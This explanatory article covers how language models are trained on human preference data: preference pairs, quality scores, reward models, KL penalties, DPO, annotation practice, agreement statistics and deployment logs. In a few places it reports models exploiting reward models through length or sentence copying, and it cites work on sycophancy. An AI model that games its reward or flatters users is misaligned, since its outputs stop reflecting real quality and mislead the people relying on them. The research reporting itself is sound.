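# Training language models on datasets of human preferences and quality scores

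## What is a dataset of judged outputs, and how is a policy learned from it?

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, after which it can continue almost any passage plausibly, but plausible text is often wrong or useless. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold, which a model should know about but should not assert half the time. Training the model to imitate good human answers helps. However, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the usual objective for this training does not distinguish an invented fact from a slightly different synonym, and it pushes the model towards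 every human example, including the poor ones.

Developers also train language models on judged outputs. They collect outputs (the texts a model writes for prompts), attach a judgement to each, and then adjust the model so that outputs like the better-judged ones become more probable. A judgement is any recorded verdict, from a careful score to a thumbs-up. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on the field, Lambert writes that this works so well partly because people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

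### One prompt, three records

Suppose a model writes two outputs for the prompt "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?" According to output A, the green chlorophyll breaks down and reveals yellow pigments that were in the leaf all summer. According to output B, frost stains the leaf. A dataset can store a judgment of these outputs in three forms.

| Record | What the dataset contains |
|---|---|
| Preference pair | The prompt, with A marked as chosen and B as rejected |
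| Quality scores | The prompt with A and the score 5 out of 5; the prompt with B and the score 2 out of 5 |
| Binary feedback | The prompt with A and a thumbs-up |

The preference pair shows that A is better than B, but not whether A is excellent or merely less wrong. Lambert notes that in practice both outputs in a pair may be incorrect. The scores show how good each output is. They can also be turned into a pair by setting the highest-scored output against a lower-scored one, but a pair cannot be turned back into scores. The third record contains only A. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* that this is normal in a product, because users see one output and cannot be expected to rate a range of alternatives. Often users do not rate even that one, and the developer has to infer a judgement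 from what they do next, which is called implicit feedback. For example, a user who copies a translation unchanged probably found it good, while one who rewrites it probably did not.

Most training uses pairs, and the common justification is that people compare more reliably than they score. The evidence is mixed. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons because people in early trials struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. But Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence found the opposite in a machine translation experiment. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, reached 0.51 for five-point scores and only 0.39 for pairs, after the experimenters had removed inconsistent raters from the scores and contested items from the pairs. It is hard to choose between two translations that differ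 by only a few words. This result comes from one task and may not carry over to chatbots, but it is reason enough to check whether comparisons are more reliable for each dataset.

The records come from three sources:

- **Paid annotation.** Developers hire annotators, who judge outputs under written instructions.
- **Deployment logs.** A product in use stores its outputs together with its users' ratings, clicks and corrections.
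- **Curation.** Researchers assemble records from existing or specially generated outputs, often by a rule that spares anyone from judging each case. In mathematics a correct solution can serve as the chosen output and an incorrect one as the rejected. Lambert describes a version for instructions about form: ask a model for a poem in which every sentence begins with "g", ask again without that condition, and store both poems under the first prompt, with the poem that meets the condition as chosen.

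### The models behind the data

Researchers who train language models on judgements call the model a policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. A policy, written π(y | x), gives the probability of each possible output y for a prompt x. This probability is the product of the model's probabilities for the successive tokens (pieces of text) in the output.

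Kreutzer and colleagues calculate that a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 30,000^100 possible outputs of 100 tokens. A dataset of a million judgements covers almost none of them, so the policy can learn about the rest only by generalising.

It therefore matters which outputs the dataset holds, and that depends on the model that wrote them, called the logging policy. This may be the model the developer now wants to improve, an earlier version of it, or a different model. A commercial system usually shows only its most probable output, so its log contains very little about the alternatives.

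Training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to imitate a set of example outputs by raising their probability. Developers then usually use the resulting model as the starting point for training on judgements and keep a frozen copy as the reference model, from which the policy should not move too far.

Kreutzer and colleagues consider it too risky to update a live system's policy each time a user gives feedback, because some feedback is hostile, unrepresentative or easy to misread. They cite the chatbot Tay as an example of what can go wrong. It is safer to store the judgements and train on them later. In the strict sense, offline training means training on a fixed dataset without generating or judging any new outputs during training.

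### Two routes from the records to a policy

The first method uses a second model, called a reward model. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number that predicts how highly a judge would rate the output. Developers typically build the reward model from a copy of the language model, with one added layer that produces the number.

With quality scores, the developer can train the reward model to predict them directly. Preference pairs contain no numbers, so something has to connect a choice between two outputs with a score for each. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every output has a hidden score r and that the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

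P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, it gives about a 73% chance that judges prefer A, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The assumption is strong because if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, it requires A to beat C about 88% of the time, even if actual judges choose differently. The formula also doesn't distinguish a crowd in which 73% firmly prefer A from a single judge who wavers and picks A 73% of the time.

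To fit the reward model, the developer minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all pairs. Before training, the two scores in a pair are roughly equal and the loss is about 0.69. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen output scores 1 higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower, so the pairs that the reward model misranks contribute most.

Now the policy can train against the reward model. It writes an output for a prompt, the reward model scores the output, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (for years the standard choice was proximal policy optimization, or PPO) raises the probability of outputs with high scores. Left alone, this process goes wrong, because the reward model has seen only outputs of the sort in the dataset and can give high scores to strange text far outside it. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a KL penalty and maximised

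R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take β = 0.1. An output that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model loses about 0.23 from its reward, so the change is worth making only if the reward model rates the output higher by more than that. (Averaged over the policy's outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another; hence the name.) The penalty also preserves some variety, since without it the policy may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

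The second route trains the policy directly on the records, without a separate reward model. In the simplest version, the developer keeps only the highly rated outputs and runs supervised fine-tuning on them. Other methods weight each output by its score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs, raising the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, and again uses the reference model to limit how far the policy moves from it.

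Only the second route, direct training, is strictly offline. In the first, the human judgements may be fixed, but the policy keeps generating new outputs and the reward model keeps scoring them. (Ziegler and colleagues use "offline" more loosely, for the case where all the human judgements concern outputs of the original model.) A reward model extends a small number of judgements to any output, including those no annotator saw, but it extends its mistakes too. Direct training is far simpler to run, but it learns only from the stored outputs.

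### From translation logs to chatbots

Early work was in machine translation, where companies already had systems in use and logs of user reactions. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, showed that a translation system could improve from feedback on an older system's outputs. They gained up to 2 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, though their feedback was simulated. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used real user logs from eBay. They found star ratings of translated product titles too unreliable to help, but signals from users' searches and clicks did improve the system. A year later, Ziegler and colleagues used paid judgements to train a general-purpose model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters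 (the adjustable numbers inside a model). After about 5,000 comparisons, its style had changed enough that people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Training was less successful for summarisation, where even after 60,000 comparisons the policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some annotators used copying as a quick test of accuracy.

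Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries in 2020, with closer supervision of their annotators and a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained by imitation alone. Some of the advantage came from length, and across the group's policies it shrank by about five points once they controlled for this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to instructions of every kind and called the result InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the imitation stage, which used about 13,000 prompts, and ranked outputs for another 33,000. A further 31,000 prompts needed no human labels because the reward model scored the outputs. Annotators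 preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the policy had moved towards the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and matched or beat PPO without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. This made preference training possible for groups that could not run the full reinforcement learning process.

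### Judged outputs in present training

Developers now use preference data alongside other kinds of training. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual parts of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned from raw text. The reward in reinforcement learning often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, and involves no preferences. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, two openly documented model families, were trained in that order, with supervised fine-tuning first, then DPO on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

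Human judges are also used less in the preference stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the preference pairs used to train Olmo 3. For 125,000 of them, a rule of thumb determined which output was better. The AI model GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000, and 10,000 more cover conversations of several turns. *Olmo 3* (2025) justifies the rule by arguing that the gap in quality between the two outputs is mainly what matters, so an unremarkable output is useful when paired with a worse one. "Preference" is a slightly odd word for such a pair, since no person chose between the outputs, but the training method treats it the same as a pair judged by a person.

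Commercial developers give much less detail. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on ideal outputs from humans or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of reward signals for, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In April 2025, OpenAI added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the mixture, but it gave neither the weights nor the amount of data. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown, and as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

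A broader survey of disclosure gives similar results. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions. Twelve of these concern how a company acquires its data, including user data, new human-made data, the instructions given to the people who make it, and synthetic data. The companies averaged 31% on those twelve, with Google scoring 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI zero. The average across all 100 questions fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40, but the size of the fall is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues had replaced or rewritten most of the questions and made several stricter. None of the twelve questions is specifically about preference data, and a company could answer them all without revealing how many judgements it used.

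By the spring of 2026, legal pressure had done little to make developers disclose their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of that data, but Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Openly downloadable models only partly solve the problem. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the description of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

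## How are judgements collected from paid annotators?

Most public knowledge of paid annotation comes from research teams that published their procedures. Lambert describes the business from the buyer's side in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer can recruit annotators itself or use a vendor such as Scale AI, which recruits and manages them for many customers. The work goes through much the same stages either way.

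### Prompts, outputs and instructions

Researchers choose the prompts first, which limits what the judgements can be about. Stiennon and colleagues began with about 3 million Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary. They kept 123,169 after applying several filters, one of which removed every post whose summary fell outside 24 to 48 tokens, to keep length from driving the judgements. About two thirds of the remaining posts concern relationships.

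Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) needed a wider range of prompts for a general chatbot. Their Nvidia dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, takes its prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT, and includes a mix of topics, languages and levels of complexity. Under its guidelines, annotators skip any prompt that asks for medical, legal or financial advice, for unsafe content or for knowledge of events after July 2024. A policy trained on this dataset therefore learns almost nothing from it about answering medical questions or refusing dangerous requests.

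The developer then needs at least two outputs for each prompt. Stiennon and colleagues used outputs from the current policy, the model it had started from and various baselines, along with summaries by the Reddit posters themselves, and admit they had no systematic plan for the mixture. The outputs in HelpSteer3 came from 17 models, including a Gemma with 2 billion parameters and a Nemotron with 340 billion, and two different models answered each prompt. Lambert advises buyers to collect judgements on outputs of the model they are training, which means returning to the annotators as the model changes.

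Written instructions are meant to make annotators judge which output is better in the same way. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes the guidelines for HelpSteer3's predecessor. Annotators consider whether an output follows the prompt's instructions, whether it is correct, how well it is formatted and how clear it is, with earlier criteria outweighing later ones. They may call an output "slightly better" only if the two do equally well on instructions and correctness, and they should choose "much better" if one is correct and the other is not. If everything else is tied, they pick the shorter output. Stiennon and colleagues also ordered their criteria, starting with whether a summary captures the essence of the post, but they told annotators that there were no firm rules for trading one criterion against another and that they would learn how to do so through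 practice and feedback.

These instructions affect what a reward model learns. For programming tasks in HelpSteer3, annotators were instructed to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those judgements picked the correct program in 54.8% of the coding cases in JudgeBench, a benchmark of paired right and wrong answers. A model trained only on judgements about science and mathematics did so in 66.7% of them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the guidelines explain the difference, since only correctness counts in the benchmark.

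### Training the annotators and showing them the outputs

Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries themselves to find out where they disagreed before drafting instructions for annotators. They hired annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and two vendors, and gave them paid training on a shared set of summaries. After some comparisons, annotators immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept annotators who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. They paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, so nobody earned more by rushing. They also ran a chat room and office hours for questions about difficult cases.

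This supervision was a reaction to the work of Ziegler and colleagues, whose annotators had rewarded something other than what the researchers meant by quality. However, it makes the researchers' taste the standard. Stiennon and colleagues consider that acceptable for summaries but probably not for tasks where people disagree about what the model should do.

Annotation interfaces differ in how much detail they collect. Lambert describes a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale used in early work at Anthropic that has no midpoint and so rules out ties. The HelpSteer datasets also exclude ties. Annotators choose among three strengths of preference in each direction or mark neither output as valid. Wang and colleagues wanted to keep annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look for small differences. Stiennon and colleagues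 added an unusual step in which annotators wrote down what they understood each summary to mean before seeing the Reddit post. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knows the post would miss. The annotators then recorded on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Developers often discard this extra detail and train only on which output was preferred.

In a longer conversation, annotators may judge the outputs at every turn, and the conversation continues from the output they chose. Lambert notes that it is an open question whether the person who wrote the prompts should also judge the outputs, since that person may be the easiest to flatter.

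### A contract for half a million dollars

Lambert gives an example of a small contract that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. The developer first has to find a vendor with available annotators. Vendors favour large budgets and well-known customers, and they often discount the first batches to win repeat business. Specialists in mathematics or programming have to be booked weeks ahead. Contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data, which may be one reason open datasets of human judgements are rare. According to Lambert, some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

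The judgements arrive in weekly batches. The developer uses the first weeks for calibration, training on each batch, finding problems in the data, and revising the instructions. It will probably discard a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should visibly improve the model. This works only if the developer can feed each batch straight into training and evaluation. A team that cannot do so has little feedback to give the vendor, but the deliveries continue, and the team ends up paying for judgements on outputs from models it does not trust. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a finished model. His account is one practitioner's view of a market in which demand exceeded supply, and he expects the process to become cheaper and more automated.

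### The summary comparisons of 2020

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, which took annotators thousands of hours. Most comparisons were each judged by one annotator, but 10% to 20% of each annotator's work came from a shared pool so that the team could measure agreement. Most batches also included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries. A change in how often annotators preferred one source would have meant that their standards were drifting, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

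Annotators agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons and with the researchers on about 73%, where chance would give 50%. On the comparisons the researchers had judged most often, they agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the annotators 77%, a difference within the margin of error. Agreement between researchers was higher when the two summaries differed more. It was about 65% when both came from the same trained policy and about 80% when a model wrote one and a person wrote the other. It rose to about 95% after the researchers discussed the cases, which suggests that many disagreements arose because one of them had overlooked something, although people who discuss a case may also simply give way.

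Asking three annotators and taking the majority raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers still chose to pay for one judgement per comparison and cover more comparisons. Discarding data usually made the reward model worse. Judgements that annotators had marked as uncertain were less useful than confident ones but still worth including, and leaving out the annotators who agreed least with others did not help. This makes sense if errors are mostly random, because judgements that are right 60% of the time still move the reward model slightly in the right direction.

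The larger of the two policies trained on these comparisons had 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time after correction for length. They rated 45% of its summaries 7 out of 7 for overall quality, compared with 23% of the human-written summaries and 20% of those from a model of the same size trained by imitation. Although trained only on Reddit posts, it also summarised news articles nearly as well as a model trained on news summaries. The team's own annotators again judged the summaries, so the policy succeeded by the standard the researchers had taught them.

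### HelpSteer3-Preference

HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 samples, each with a prompt, two outputs and a combined judgement. Just under half are general questions. The rest cover programming (8,857), conversations in 13 languages other than English (8,063) and science and mathematics (4,918). More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Those judging science needed a relevant degree, those judging programs had worked in software engineering, and those judging other languages had to be fluent. Annotators could search the web but not consult a chatbot. Over half of the general and science annotators were in the United States, while a quarter of the programming annotators were in the United States, a fifth in India and 15% in Egypt.

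Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgement per comparison, while Wang and colleagues collected three to five and filtered them heavily. Suppose four annotators give +1, +2, +2 and −3, where positive numbers favour the second output. The team keeps the three judgements closest to each other and drops the −3. The remaining three average 1.67, which rounds to 2, the score for the second output being "better". The team discards the sample if the closest three still differ by more than two points, as with −1, +2 and +3, or if any annotator found neither output valid. If the average rounds to zero, the sample stays in the published dataset, but the team does not train reward models on it.

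To report agreement on such data, researchers use statistics that correct for chance. Cohen's κ and Krippendorff's α are both of the form

agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random judgements would give. The annotators of the summary dataset disagreed 28% of the time, and chance would produce about 50%, so their 72% agreement corresponds to roughly 1 − 0.28/0.50 = 0.44. The two statistics differ mainly in how they estimate chance and in how many raters they can handle. With graded judgements, both can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The κ used for the HelpSteer datasets weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four steps counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

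For HelpSteer3 this κ is 0.89, compared with 0.44, but it is calculated after filtering that keeps only the three most similar judgements, which is bound to raise agreement. Wang and colleagues published the intermediate figures for the 2024 predecessor. Its κ was 0.49 for the raw preferences, which indicates only moderate agreement between annotators. It rose to 0.84 after they dropped the outliers and the samples with wide disagreement, and to 0.88 after they also dropped samples with an average near zero. The filtering produces cleaner labels, but it also removes any minority view, including one that reflects a lasting difference of values.

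Ratings also varied by vendor. Scale AI's annotators, who judged the English data, mostly chose "better" or "much better". Translated's annotators, who judged the other languages, more often chose "slightly better". The vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the models' outputs differed less.

Wang and colleagues tested the dataset by training reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. RM-Bench and JudgeBench measure how often a reward model prefers the better of two outputs.

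| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English parts | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3, everything | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| Best earlier published reward models | 70.1% | 64.3% |

The improvement over earlier published models is partly due to the starting model, since the same Llama trained on the 2024 dataset also beats them. Combining all the parts gave a worse reward model than using either the English or the multilingual judgements alone. The annotators rewarded somewhat different things, and the English judgements in particular produced a stronger preference for long outputs.

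The benchmark scores were also poor predictors of which reward model would train the better policy. Training Llama with the English reward model raised its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with an AI judge, from 62.4 to 87.0. Training the same Llama with the multilingual reward model, which had scored higher on RM-Bench, raised it only to 69.8.

### Should people score one output or compare two?

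Comparisons remain the usual choice. For example, *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) released 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to questions. Kreutzer and colleagues objected in 2020 that the work on summaries and language models had adopted comparisons without evaluating their reliability. Stiennon and colleagues did publish agreement rates, but agreement on comparisons alone cannot show whether scores would have been more reliable.

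In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested how consistently people score translations and compare them in pairs. They used 400 pairs of English translations of German sentences, with the two translations in each pair coming from different systems. Sixteen university students scored the 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 compared the pairs, with "no preference" allowed. Some items appeared twice to check whether each student was consistent. The table gives the agreement between students, measured by Krippendorff's α.

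| Judgements included | Five-point scores | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| All, after adjusting for each student's use of the scale | 0.28 | not possible |
| Only the more self-consistent students | 0.51 (8 of 16 students) | 0.39 (5 of 14 students) |
| Only the less contested translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The figures in the third row were calculated after a filter removed inconsistent students from both tasks but kept all the translations. The threshold differed between the two groups, and only five students remained in one of them. Without a filter, scores and pairwise comparisons are equally reliable. If the filter removes contested translations instead of inconsistent students, comparisons are slightly more reliable. The experiment therefore shows that unreliable scores are easier to repair than unreliable comparisons, not that people score more reliably than they compare.

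One reason is that an experimenter can correct for a student's scoring habits. If a lenient student gives mostly fours and fives and a strict one mostly twos and threes, they may still agree completely on which translations are better. Subtracting each student's average and dividing by the spread of that student's scores removes the difference. Kreutzer and colleagues had no equivalent correction for pairs. The students also found it hard to choose between two similar or similarly bad translations, and an answer of "no preference" does not show whether both were good or both were bad. When scoring, the students found it especially hard to weigh different kinds of error against each other and to rate long sentences with very few but serious errors.

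Other results favoured comparing pairs. Students agreed more with their own earlier judgements when comparing than when scoring (α of 0.51 against 0.40), although with so few people this difference could be chance. They also found comparing slightly easier, rating it 5.7 on a scale where 10 is very easy, against 4.8 for scoring.

The experimenters fitted one reward model to the scores and another to the pairs, and used each to improve a translation system that started at 27.0 BLEU on transcripts of TED talks. The reward model built from scores took the system to 28.1, and the one built from pairs to 27.8. Training directly on the 800 scored translations, without a reward model, gave 27.5. A gain of 1.1 points is large for 800 translations, but the experimenters had also trained the reward models on 90,000 other translations with automatically calculated scores, to keep them from memorising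 the small dataset. Human translations of similar talks, where available, would have brought about 7 points. Using only the more self-consistent students had raised α from 0.28 to 0.51 but left the result at 28.1, so in this case a large improvement in measured agreement did not improve the policy.

### Both forms on the same outputs

HelpSteer2-Preference allows a larger test with chatbot outputs, because its annotators scored two outputs and then compared them. The preferences mostly followed the scores, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. But when two outputs had the same helpfulness score, annotators showed a consistent preference for one in 45.5% of cases. This is good evidence for comparisons, since people can tell apart many outputs that get the same score on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues also found in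 early experiments that turning scores into pairs gave poor training data for Bradley–Terry reward models.

They then trained reward models on each form and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one output is known to be better. The model trained on helpfulness scores reached 93.0%. Training on the comparisons with the standard Bradley–Terry loss gave 91.5%, but this loss ignores how strongly annotators preferred the winner. Wang and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the strength of the preference, m:

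loss = −m · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Counting a "much better" pair (m = 3) three times as much as a "slightly better" one (m = 1) raised the result for comparisons to 92.7%, almost level with the result for scores. Taking the reward model trained on scores and training it further on the comparisons gave 93.7%, so each kind of data seems to contain information the other lacks.

The differences are small, though, and come from a single benchmark, RewardBench. The later HelpSteer3 paper stopped using it because the best models already scored close to the maximum and some of its "better" outputs could be recognised by their formatting. Annotators had also scored both outputs just before comparing them, which probably made the scores and comparisons more alike than if different people had supplied each.

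The choice also depends on what the developer wants to do with the data. A comparison of two outputs contains no information about their absolute quality, so a reward model trained on comparisons doesn't learn to predict it. The rewards that Wang and colleagues' best model gave to the RewardBench outputs ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and each is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other outputs for the same prompt. A reward model trained on scores makes predictions on the original scale, where 4 meant perfectly helpful and 0 not helpful at all. A developer who wants to keep only good outputs for supervised fine-tuning can therefore set a minimum score with this model, but not with one trained on comparisons. However, a score also reflects how each annotator uses the scale, and correcting for this requires enough scores from each annotator to estimate their habits. Under the HelpSteer3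 guidelines, annotators give each output five scores before comparing the outputs, which lets the developer choose later which kind of data to use but makes every sample slower to judge.

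## What do the logs of a deployed system reveal about quality?

Unlike paid annotators, users of a product have their own work to do, so only a few rate its outputs. Most just click, copy, rewrite, complain or leave, and the product logs these actions. The logs cost little to collect and come from the people the system is meant to serve, but it is hard to tell what they measure.

### Signals in a log

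| Signal | Usual interpretation | What else may cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or stars | The user judged the output | Feelings about the product or the company |
| Click on a result | The text was useful | Interest in the item, or its place on the page |
| Copying or sharing unchanged | The output was good enough to use | Copying it to check it or to show someone a mistake |
| Editing | Something was wrong | Personal taste, or a change of plan |
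| Rephrased request | The output missed the point | An unclear first request |
| Complaint or correction | The output was wrong | A mistaken user, or a justified refusal |
| Thanks | The output was good | Politeness |
| Silence or leaving | Unclear | Satisfaction or giving up |

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* also lists whether a user returns the next day, although its experiments use a heart reaction.

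Some researchers discard the ambiguous cases. The labelling instructions in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), on training a small model from its users' reactions, count a reaction only if it is a clear verdict on the result. They exclude sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort. Clicks and copies are harder to filter this way because such data contain no definite negatives, as *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper adds that some outputs attract reactions more readily than others. A user who does not copy an explanation may have read and understood it, while users often need to copy a block of code to use it.

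A log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may miss some of the worst failures. In the user study *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant outputs. But when a problem seemed more serious or looked like a technical fault, some looked for a reporting link or customer support instead. A five-star scale was no better, because participants found it unclear and unnecessarily detailed.

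### Who gives feedback, and on which outputs?

Users rarely give explicit ratings. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 people used a coding assistant called Cider Chat over nine weeks, for about 36,000 turns. They rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites rates of 0.5% to 5% for commercial systems, with users rating outputs on some topics ten to thirty times as often as on others.

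A large product still collects plenty of ratings at such rates, but they may not be representative. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and that 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied users leave a rating. The log then contains 6 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, so only 23% of the ratings are positive although 60% of the users are satisfied. Having more users would not correct this, because the proportion would stay the same.

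A developer also can't assume that the bias always runs in this direction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of sampled ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. The paper warns that raters are self-selected and that their conversations may differ from ordinary ones. Without knowing how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings, nobody can tell whether these figures overstate or understate satisfaction among all users.

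Users see only one output, so a thumbs-up or thumbs-down does not show how other outputs would have compared. The log also lacks the variety of outputs that statistical methods usually need to correct for how the system chose what to show, as Kreutzer and colleagues note in their 2020 overview.

Consent also affects what the logs contain. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* reports that in 2026, consumers' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok are all used for training unless the user opts out. Meta lets users in the EU and the UK object, but gives those in the United States no way to opt out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented its change as a choice for users, with conversations kept for five years if they agree. The change excludes business and API customers, so this source of training data contains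 little of the work that companies do with Claude.

### Stars and searches at eBay

The eBay study of 2018 is unusually informative because Kreutzer and colleagues had both explicit and implicit feedback for the same task, translating English product titles into Spanish. Shoppers who hovered over a translated title saw the original and were invited to rate the translation out of five stars. The log contained about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. The team averaged the ratings for each title, and more than half the titles had an average of five stars.

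Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (Spearman's ρ, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.05). But the experts hardly agreed with one another either (κ = 0.12), so this does not prove that the shoppers were wrong. Most of the titles are strings of keywords, which makes it hard to say what a good translation is. Three other annotators, who only had to accept or reject a shopper's rating, agreed with each other more (κ = 0.45). They accepted 42.3% of the ratings, mostly high ones.

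One translated title, for a packet of bean seeds in three colours, got one star from shoppers and an average of 4.66 from the experts. The translation had moved "King" from the name of the purple variety to that of the green one, which may justify the shoppers' low rating. They may also have disliked the picture, the seeds or the way eBay handled their order, and the star rating does not record the reason.

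To find out whether the ratings could still improve a translation system, the team started with one trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs from other kinds of text, such as parliamentary debates and film subtitles. They measured its progress with BLEU, which compares a translation with a human reference:

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the proportion of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same proportions for sequences of two, three and four words. B lowers the score if the translation is shorter than the reference, and is otherwise 1. Suppose the reference is "funda de piel negra para iPhone" (black leather case for iPhone) and the system writes "cuero", another word for leather, instead of "piel". Then five of six words match, but only three of five pairs, one of four triples and none of the three four-word sequences,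 so BLEU penalises a good synonym. Researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, here 1,000 titles, which makes the score less erratic but still penalises synonyms.

| Training on the log of star ratings | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 28.38 |
| Translations weighted by their real ratings | 28.19 |
| Translations weighted by shuffled ratings | 28.19 |
| Imitation of all logged translations | 31.98 |
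| Imitation plus a reward for overlap, all translations | 34.47 |
| The same, five-star translations only | 34.35 |
| The same, a random selection of equal size | 34.16 |

The most important comparison is between the second and third rows. In both runs, the system trained on the same translations and the same collection of ratings, but in the shuffled run the team assigned the ratings to the translations at random. Only the link between each translation and its own rating differed, so the equal results show that this method gained nothing from that link. A different method might still learn something from the ratings, so the control does not prove that they contain no information.

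Using a reward model did not help. Its predictions correlated at only 0.12 with the shoppers' actual ratings. Training with it raised the predicted ratings but left BLEU at 28.41, and the number of edits needed to turn the translations into the references rose from about 58 to 64 per 100 words. The reward model had greatly overrated translations with serious errors.

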